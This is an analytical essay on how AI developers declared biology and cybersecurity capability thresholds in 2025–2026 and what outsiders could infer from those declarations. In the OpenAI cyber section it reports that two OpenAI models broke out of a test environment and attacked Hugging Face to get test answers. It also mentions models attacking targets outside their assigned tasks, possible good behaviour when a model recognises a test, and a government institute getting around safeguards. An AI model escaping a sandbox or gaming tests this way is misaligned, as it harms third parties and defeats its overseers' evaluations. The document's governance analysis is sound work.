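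A statement like this can be more informative than "treated as High" when the developer declares cautiously. Suppose 20 of 100 models can give novices dangerous help. A cautious developer puts the High label on 19 of these, and also on 48 of the 80 harmless models because it cannot clear them. An outsider who sees the label should raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 28% (19 of 67), but should lower it to 3% (1 of 33) on hearing that the developer has cleared the model.

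The calculation depends on the developer being equally cautious when it clears a model, and there is some reason to doubt that OpenAI was with gpt-oss. OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, which it described as already close to High, so a score below o3's is reassuring only if the gap is large. OpenAI also wanted to release gpt-oss, and clearing it allowed the release.

Outsiders can check the claim, however, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain gpt-oss and look for abilities that OpenAI missed. Nobody outside the company can do this with ChatGPT agent. A developer that privately thought its model was dangerous would be taking a serious risk by publishing the weights, because it could not withdraw them once somebody proved the model dangerous. The finding will become less reliable over time, since attackers can use better training methods and tools than OpenAI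 had in August 2025.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Before releasing a model under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to conclude that the model had not crossed a threshold requiring stricter safeguards. For Opus 4.5, it warned that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

A model crosses one of these thresholds, AI R&D-4, if it can do everything expected of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic could clear a model on its scores alone if they fell below a set level, which Opus 4.5 had roughly reached. The company therefore also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could do the whole job. Anthropic argued that the model would struggle to stay coherent over several weeks of work and lacked a junior researcher's judgement.

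The tests were even less useful for Opus 4.6, which had saturated most of the automated ones. Anthropic relied mainly on another survey, in which none of 16 employees thought better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Employees know the work well, but outsiders can't verify a survey of so few people inside the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that releasing the model under ASL-3 was correct but that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

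The higher weapons threshold, CBRN-4, concerned help that would raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic found this difficult to assess because its knowledge of such programmes was limited, in part by restrictions on much of the information. In a trial with experts, participants using Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher than participants had with earlier models, but their protocols still contained errors that made them unworkable. Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold, but admitted that this was "less clear" than it would have liked.

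Anthropic thus applied the label when it could not clearly rule out the lower threshold, but accepted an unclear rule-out for the higher ones. The evidence may justify this difference, but costs could also explain it, because ASL-3 was ready and affordable while the company had never fully defined ASL-4. According to GovAI, one reason Anthropic gave for changing the policy was that the company had a motive not to declare a higher threshold crossed, since doing so could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A clearance is therefore weaker evidence for outsiders when the alternative would have been very expensive for the developer.

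Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. In the announcement, it said it had hoped the thresholds would help create agreement about risk. A company that crossed one would adopt safeguards and use its evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. But Anthropic said the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that the science of testing models was not developed enough to give decisive answers. It gave the inconclusive biology tests as its example.

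Two further problems made this ambiguity harder to deal with. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so a weak case for action was unlikely to persuade them. And some of the protections envisaged for later levels were more than any single company could achieve alone. Anthropic gave the example of RAND's highest security standard, which RAND itself describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

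In the new policy, Anthropic keeps the term ASL-3 for protections already in use and stops defining higher levels in advance. It asks developers of more capable models to make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, but concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

The rewrite also replaced the AI research threshold, which had become very hard to rule out. The new threshold covered a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Opus 4.6 might have been near the old threshold, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes it as far from fully automating the work covered by the new one. Anthropic no longer faced a difficult decision because the threshold had changed, not because it had found better evidence. The company has since revised the threshold twice more, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version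 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Risk Reports

The most useful addition for outsiders is the Risk Report, which Anthropic has promised to publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It describes the threats, the models' abilities and the safeguards together, and gives Anthropic's estimate of the remaining risk. It must also explain why the company believes the benefits justify that risk.

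The first report, published with the new policy, gave these assessments:

| Threat | Anthropic's assessment, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4.6 because of what the model, without safeguards, might help a novice do. The assessment in the first row covers the risk that remains with safeguards in place, which a capability category doesn't show. For most purposes this assessment is more relevant, because the remaining risk is what the public is exposed to.

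The assessments can also change by degrees. In August 2026, after incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models acting in unintended ways, from very low to low. But it has not published probabilities for these terms. In its summaries of several models released since June, Anthropic (2026) describes the remaining risk from chemical and biological weapons as "low but not negligible", without the "very" that it used for known weapons in February. Readers cannot tell how large the change is, or whether Anthropic intended one.

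GovAI at first viewed the new policy rather negatively, but became more positive after studying it more closely. It thought a company did better to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it would not fulfill. It also valued the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals. Its greatest concern was that Anthropic no longer implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

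A pause would have been a very costly signal, and GovAI argues that it could have prompted others to act. GovAI doesn't expect the same effect from a report that finds the risk unacceptable but still defends releasing the model. The loss is limited, though, because GovAI already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause for when competitors went ahead without similar safeguards.

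GovAI also objected that the system still relies on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The February policy required an outside review only if a report covered a model that had reached the AI research threshold and the report was significantly redacted. Anthropic decides whether the first condition holds, and its leaders, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the second does. The Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request a review since April 2026. In July, Anthropic began requiring itself to disclose in general terms when it redacts a report, but reduced the number of employees entitled to see the full text.

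### CB-1 and CB-2

In its recent system cards, Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. CB-1 is roughly the old CBRN-3 threshold with radiological and nuclear weapons removed, while CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams.

Anthropic has treated every model it released between June and early October 2026 as having CB-1 abilities and placed none of them above CB-2. The table summarises what it reported about novel weapons. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, as do Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. The Fable versions have more safeguards and are available to the public.

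| Model | Release | Anthropic's reasoning on novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Below CB-2, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Sonnet 5 | June | Limited help to people without expertise; effect on experts uncertain |
| Opus 5 | July | Similar to Mythos 5 on automated tests, but weaker on other evidence |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September | Weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement |
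| Opus 5.5 | September | Similar to Mythos 5.1, with the same weaknesses |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | Well below Opus 5.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | October | Well below Opus 5.5 |

CB-1 describes the danger more precisely than ASL-3, which named a set of safeguards but not the threat that had led Anthropic to apply them. But outsiders now learn less about a particular model from CB-1 than they did from ASL-3 in May 2025. When Opus 4 received the ASL-3 label and Sonnet 4 did not, outsiders could tell that Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4. Anthropic now gives every new model the CB-1 label, including its latest small model, Haiku 5.5, which received it on the basis of automated tests alone, so the label no longer helps outsiders compare new models.

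The doubt remains under the new name. Anthropic writes in its summary of Opus 5 that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes the threshold for known weapons. It treats Opus 5 as passing because it treated earlier, generally weaker models the same way. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz finds this approach sensible. It is a reasonable way to choose safeguards, but it makes a new model's label depend on an earlier precautionary judgement that nobody has confirmed.

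Anthropic's wording is also inconsistent. On the same web page, it says that Mythos 5 has abilities in areas such as biology that "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves", and that it thinks Sonnet 5 can significantly help people with basic training produce known weapons. A reader who saw only the entry for Sonnet 5 would conclude that Anthropic had settled the question, but its statements about Opus 5, a stronger model, show that it had not.

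The findings on CB-2 are more informative because Anthropic gives reasons about individual models. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research after relying on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Outsiders can at least consider whether these weaknesses would stop a well-funded team, and check whether the next model improves on them.

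Anthropic cleared Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 largely by comparing them with the stronger Opus 5.5, so a mistake about Opus 5.5 could affect all three findings. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that Anthropic depends on tests that require a lot of human work. Such tests may be more realistic than computer-marked quizzes, but they are harder for outsiders to repeat.

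Anthropic also narrowed the threshold's definition on 26 May. In February the threshold had covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new definition covered a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use such a model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said the revision would better track the threat it was concerned about.

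The change makes the negative findings hard to compare over time. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift in producing novel weapons. In June, it wrote in the system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's view of what its best model could do had changed considerably, yet both models were officially below the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic again judged, in a later Risk Report, that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant actors and still not meet the new threshold.

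Mythos 5 might not have crossed the February threshold. That version covered only weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, whereas the May version also covers weapons with comparable consequences. Anthropic raised the amount of help a model must give to cross the threshold and lowered the amount of damage the weapon must be able to do. But someone who knew only that every model had been "below CB-2" would have missed the most important change in the company's assessment.

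Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have filters designed to block help with known weapons. Opus 5.5 and the Fable models also have broader restrictions on biology research that could be used for good or harm. All of these models have the same formal status, CB-1 but not CB-2, so the extra restrictions show which ones Anthropic considers closer to the higher threshold.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that developers already make many decisions in the grey area between the two thresholds and should add warning levels there. The levels would depend on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. They would give outsiders a name for the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which they must now infer from the filters. But Anthropic would have more boundaries to be unsure about, unless it could measure a single obstacle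 more reliably than it has measured the overall ability to make a weapon.

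## OpenAI's High and Critical cybersecurity ratings in 2026

From ChatGPT agent onwards, OpenAI described its biology rating as a precaution. In cybersecurity, it moved from a precaution to a firm finding in less than a month. On 7 August 2026 it wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model called Astra, and on 1 September it wrote that Astra met the threshold. Outsiders could therefore compare a precautionary declaration with an affirmative one about the same model under the same framework.

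### How OpenAI defines the two levels

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method for using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about.

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

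- working "without human intervention" but with suitable tools, it can discover zero-days "of all severity levels" in many critical, well-protected systems that are in real use, and write exploits that work
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

These definitions mostly describe what the model itself can do. The High threshold in biology describes what a novice could do with the model's help, so a direct test needs novices and a laboratory. In cybersecurity, a company can test the model directly on real software, using its own computers. The company must still use some judgement, because the Critical definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or what "all severity levels" covers.

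If employees use a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. For a Critical model, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

Four of OpenAI's declarations in 2026 show how its wording changed:

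| Date | Model | OpenAI's position | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, without "definitive evidence" | Precautionary |
| 7 August | Astra | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Precautionary |
| 1 September | Astra | "Meets" the Critical threshold | Affirmative |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Classified as Critical | Affirmative |

### February: a precaution with a stated trigger

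OpenAI warned publicly that its models might reach High before it gave any model that rating. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that the company said in December 2025 that some upcoming models might reach High. Its models' scores on hacking puzzles had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reported that chief executive Sam Altman announced in January that the next updates to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, would reach High.

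OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the rating. OpenAI used three sets of tests as warning signs, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level puzzles, and only slightly better at attacking flawed web applications (90% against 87%). The large gain was in simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight. A scenario counted as a pass if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so this result does not show how reliably the model could complete the scenarios.

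Outsiders could learn more from this precaution than from the one OpenAI took for ChatGPT agent, when no test had measured a jump in capability. This time OpenAI stated what triggered the label and why earlier models had not received it. It also explained why passing the tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High. For example, the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and stop an attack.

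Outside testing supported both OpenAI's concern and its caveat. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find new bugs in real software. Irregular, a security company, found that the model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks but solved none of a separate set of multi-stage scenarios.

Altman's announcement was less careful. He called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'". Fortune (2026) reported this along with OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

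### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to several safety specialists, the attack appeared to meet the definition of Critical. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about this.

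One of the specialists, Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project, acknowledged that the definition left room for dispute. The models had used zero-days, but "all severity levels" might require more serious ones, such as flaws that give an attacker deep control of an operating system.

The August statement was about Astra, which OpenAI said had no part in the attack. The company had tested Astra over the previous few days and concluded the night before the statement that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It published that conclusion promptly but without any scores, so readers could not examine the reasons for it.

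OpenAI gave its reasons in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known vulnerabilities, but this was weak evidence because the model might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days during the test.

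The most important evidence came from experts who tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, one of which gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. Johnston had suggested that the definition of Critical might require this kind of result. These tests also came much closer than the February tests to showing that a model meets the definition, because it concerns zero-day exploits in real, hardened systems.

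The published examples still do not cover the whole definition. They involve one browser, one operating system and V8, which may or may not amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI also paraphrased its threshold loosely, explaining Critical as working "without a person guiding each step" when the definition requires a model to work "without human intervention". An expert who chooses the target and discards unpromising results has intervened without guiding each step. OpenAI did not say how much the experts did, so readers could not tell whether Astra met the stricter wording.

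The November rating itself added little information. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra with further training for security work, so anyone who accepted the September finding would have expected GPT-6 Cyber to be Critical too. The new information was in the results OpenAI published with the rating.

### What outsiders could check about GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI reported that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and to build exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. CNA reported that 588 of the Linux vulnerabilities were previously unknown. The table separates the claims that other organisations confirmed from those supported only by OpenAI's own statements.

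| Claim | Outside confirmation | Known only from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 81 unknown Firefox flaws | Mozilla rated them high severity and began releasing fixes | How much people guided the model |
| Exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws | Partly open to checking: maintainers received 304 critical findings | The total, and whether every exploit works |
| 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 42.4% for Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber | None reported | The whole result |
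| Stayed within its permitted targets in 99.93% of tests | None reported | The whole result |

The Firefox result is the best confirmed. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said the model had found serious flaws even after earlier AI models had helped harden the code (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). Mozilla was an early user of GPT-6 Cyber, but it had little reason to exaggerate the number of serious flaws in its own product.

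Mozilla confirmed that the flaws were real and new, but this does not show that the model worked alone, which the definition of Critical requires. Finding flaws in Firefox is also not enough to show that a model is Critical. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 reports from its own AI-assisted search, some of them about high-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledged that its own checks could miss false positives and said Mozilla's review helped it submit better reports.

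The Linux figures are harder to confirm. If OpenAI had reported only the 304 critical findings by the launch, the maintainers had not yet heard about at least 284 of the 588 unknown vulnerabilities. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, as writing that AI fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". His comment was about AI fixes generally and does not confirm OpenAI's count. OpenAI's comparison with the older GPT-5.6 Sol is informative if the numbers are right, because both models used the same testing system. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits.

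ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a specified vulnerability in a remote target. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives scores for three models, citing The Verge. GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra by about six percentage points and GPT-5.6 Cyber by about 16. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High and the two higher-scoring models Critical. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and the scores do not show where the line between High and Critical lies.

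OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would attack tempting targets outside its assigned task, as OpenAI's models had done in July. It did so in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions, against 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that OpenAI refused to say what the model had done in those runs or whether it had affected real systems. The company worried that a model might recognise a test and behave better than usual.

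Dragos, which protects industrial systems, also reported putting a model in a simulated power plant, where it found two zero-days in engineering software. ETV Bharat identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, but Help Net Security refers to OpenAI's less restricted models in general and quotes a Dragos executive as saying only "a frontier model". The result is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's technology in general than about this rating.

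### Why software evidence can be published

An AI developer can report a vulnerability privately to the software's maintainers, who can reproduce it, judge how serious it is and release a fix. Publishing the details then does much less harm, and each confirmed flaw is a small piece of evidence about the model that found it. Biology has no equivalent procedure, because nobody can protect people against a new pathogen as quickly as Mozilla updates a browser. A convincing public demonstration would stay dangerous, so Anthropic withheld much of its evidence about Claude Opus 4.

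Developers also limit what they disclose about cybersecurity. They withhold working exploits even after a fix is available, because many users install updates late. Outsiders also have to wait for some details. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it was still reporting the two V8 zero-days and had not named the browser or operating system in its other tests.

Disclosed flaws can support a claim that a model is dangerous, but they cannot show that it is below a threshold, so nobody could use them to check OpenAI's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was High and not Critical. A company that overstates its model's risk may face demands to produce the flaws, whereas one that understates the risk faces no comparable test unless the model causes an incident.

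### Paused work and restricted access

In February, anyone who logged in could use GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity abilities by default, and only frequent users of the riskier functions had to verify their identity. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a reusable method of getting around OpenAI's safeguards.

The August statement had larger consequences inside the company. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) estimates that monitoring took computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the monitored models. It also discloses a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run.

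Delaying its best models sets a company back against its competitors, so these pauses are evidence that OpenAI took the risks seriously. However, OpenAI attributed them to the Hugging Face attack as well as to Astra, and it might have paused some training without any new rating. The rules for Astra are better evidence of what the company believed about that model, because OpenAI imposed some of them specifically after the 7 August finding. At the time of the update, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused.

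OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical four days later. Its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model only until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI already considered its safeguards sufficient when it made the declaration, so it did not have to halt again. The company did not say whether it had written the general Critical standard that the framework describes. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it would have made the same declaration while its safeguards were unfinished.

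When OpenAI released Astra, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, a programme for authorised security work. OpenAI planned to extend access to every approved Daybreak Red customer within weeks, so the restriction served mainly to screen users rather than to limit their number.

### The complaint under California law

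California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Days after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the allegation as a possible first test of the new rules.

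OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but, according to the Midas Project's complaint, had not put the safeguards against misalignment in place. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It argued that a High model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, had not shown this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

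The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI's framework requires the safeguards for High models in large-scale internal use, without mentioning autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the adjacent column, which explains the danger. OpenAI's reading is plausibly what the company meant, since the danger it describes depends on autonomy, but a reader would not expect a condition in one column to limit a requirement in another.

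OpenAI's factual claim was also open to doubt. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. In the same system card, it reported that government testers had seen the model make progress after tens of hours. OpenAI had applied the High label because it was uncertain about the model's hacking ability, but it treated its uncertainty about autonomy as a reason not to apply the extra safeguards. Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now?" after the July attack, in which the models reportedly worked on their own for days.

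A violation could cost a company millions of dollars. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute shows how legal duties can discourage declarations. Suppose a company has a borderline model with unfinished safeguards, and a violation would cost it $5 million. If it declares the model High, critics can compare its safeguards with its framework, and the chance of a penalty might be 20%, for an expected cost of $1 million. If it stays silent, a regulator must first prove that the model belonged in the category, so the chance might be 2% and the expected cost $100,000. These figures are invented, but a declaration raises the expected cost whenever it makes a breach easier to prove. Most of that increase disappears if the company finishes its safeguards first, so the law also gives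 companies a reason to prepare.

SB 53 lets developers write and revise their own frameworks, so a company can also reduce its legal exposure by changing the one that binds it. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which replaced the *Preparedness Framework* as its designated framework under California law. The new document's highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. But its description of the tiers omits the promise to halt development, and OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

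OpenAI presented the document as an explanation of how it meets its legal duties, not as a response to the complaint. The company still uses the older framework for practices that go beyond the law. Even so, declaring Astra Critical in September probably carried less legal risk than the same declaration would have in February.

### How people received the Critical rating

Journalists again differed in how well they conveyed OpenAI's uncertainty. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) broke the news on 7 August and quoted the words "cannot rule out". Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) stated that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities", which OpenAI did not claim until September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the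 same day, correctly explained that the assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. The September finding made Axios' premature report look accurate, but its readers could not tell from it that the question was still open.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's pause might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of concerns about cyberattacks.

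Governments were involved partly as testers, since OpenAI promised in August to work with relevant agencies on Astra. The office of Ted Lieu, a US congressman from California, posted a news report about the August statement on its website. The report kept the phrase "could not rule out", but posting it was not a policy response.

Businesses saw the same abilities as a reason to use the models. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were already using GPT-6 Cyber when it launched. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales to companies defending themselves against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved defenders three days after the August statement (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

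The charge that warnings are marketing is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. No legitimate customer wants a model because it can help a novice make a pathogen, but a security company may well want one that finds flaws other models miss. Such customers learn from a Critical rating that OpenAI considers the model part of its most capable class of product.

Sceptics could also object that people outside OpenAI had verified little. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* described independent verification as limited and cited a security publication's warning that the benchmark results and bug fixes came from the company itself. Mozilla's statement and fixes partly answer that objection for Firefox. For most of the Linux results, outsiders would have to wait for the maintainers to examine the flaws.

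## What rival developers and states could infer

Rival developers and foreign governments read the same declarations as the public, but many can also compare the claims with their own models and test results and consult their own specialists. A rival can consider whether its own model would have received the same label. Little is on record about what any rival or government concluded, so most claims about their conclusions are inferred from public documents.

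### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) came out two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels and runs early-warning tests to see whether a model is approaching one. Deep Think reached the alert threshold for the first CBRN level. The company wrote that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the level itself. Because it could not rule this out, it released the model with extra safeguards.

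Three leading developers had made similar precautionary statements in just over ten weeks. The companies had measured their models against different thresholds, so a rival could not reliably rank the three models by danger from these statements.

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic STEM backgrounds, funding and up to a year | People with a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor" |
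| Harm | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Substantially greater ability to cause a mass-casualty event |
| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | Tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| Developer's position | Cannot rule out that it meets the threshold | No definitive evidence that it meets the threshold | Alert reached, more evaluation needed |

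Anthropic's threshold assumes an attacker with money and time but no expertise, while Google's definition limits the attacker's resources and does not mention expertise. A model that can teach a well-funded beginner over time might therefore come closer to Anthropic's threshold than to Google's. Anthropic also uses a different baseline, the online resources of 2023, which could include early chatbots that Google's comparison leaves out.

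The Frontier Model Forum's industry paper *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) plays down such differences, describing the published thresholds as typically "slight variations" on the same core idea. That fairly describes their purpose, but the Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published a month later, acknowledges that exact implementation varies. A rival trying to rank models needs to know how each company applied its threshold.

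Google relied mainly on expert opinion and Deep Think's general abilities. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios, then estimated how much likelier an attacker would be to succeed with the model and how much time it would save. They thought it would help substantially more than web searches at some stages. These were estimates, whereas Anthropic had at least scored the plans that people wrote with and without Opus 4. Interim results from outside testers also showed that Deep Think occasionally made errors that only an expert would notice.

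Even Google's alert does not always mean the same thing. Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for one of the cybersecurity levels, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it, but in that case Google concluded that Deep Think had not reached the level itself.

The word "critical" also makes the comparison harder. Google uses it for all its capability thresholds, while OpenAI reserves it for the higher of its two levels. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model had "crossed a critical threshold" in some areas. A reader used to OpenAI's terms could take this for a far more serious finding than Google had made. The article then said the model "may have" reached the alert threshold, although Google had said it definitely had.

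### What a rival can measure for itself

A competitor can avoid some of this confusion by ignoring the categories and running the tests. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both used versions of SecureBio's virology test and a public set of questions about weapons-related knowledge. For the virology test, Google used an early multiple-choice form, and xAI used only the questions without images. A rival can run either version on its own model with safeguards removed and compare the results.

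A rival would have learned more from xAI's documents than the public would. Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had released Grok 4 without publicly disclosing any safety testing. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, published some test results. Two versions of the model scored 60% and 71% on a set of virology questions, compared with an expert average of 22.1%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, they scored 47% and 44%, compared with 38.4% for experts.

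xAI described Grok 4's biology abilities as well above expert baselines and added filters for biological and chemical weapons. Yet it did not place the model in any capability category, and it called the overall risk "low". That rating takes the safeguards into account, while ASL-3 and High reflect what a model might do without them. Someone who compared only the labels could conclude that Grok 4 was the least dangerous of these models. A rival with its own scores could see that the published results gave no support for that conclusion, though they did not establish that Grok 4 was more dangerous either. xAI has continued to report such benchmarks, and xAI's card for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, lists at least five biology tests.

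Meta's lack of a declaration was harder to interpret. Its first framework set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this means a dangerous Meta model might not cross the threshold if a competitor's product already offered the same help. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' policies, quotes Meta's model card for Llama 4 as listing weapons among "critical risk areas", but the phrase refers to a subject of testing rather than a level of ability.

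Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2) instead uses the test of whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Meta also promises reports that compare each new model with a group of similar ones, which can include other developers' models. These reports would give outsiders some of the side-by-side results that, in 2025, only well-equipped rivals could produce.

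Direct evidence of uplift was scarcer than benchmark scores. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, compared seven developers' disclosures in July 2025. It found that Anthropic had disclosed one human uplift trial, its planning trial, and found no such disclosure from DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. Some of these companies may have run trials without publishing them. A rival with unpublished results of its own could judge better than the public whether Anthropic's 2.53× figure was alarming, although the comparison would be rough without Anthropic's marking scheme.

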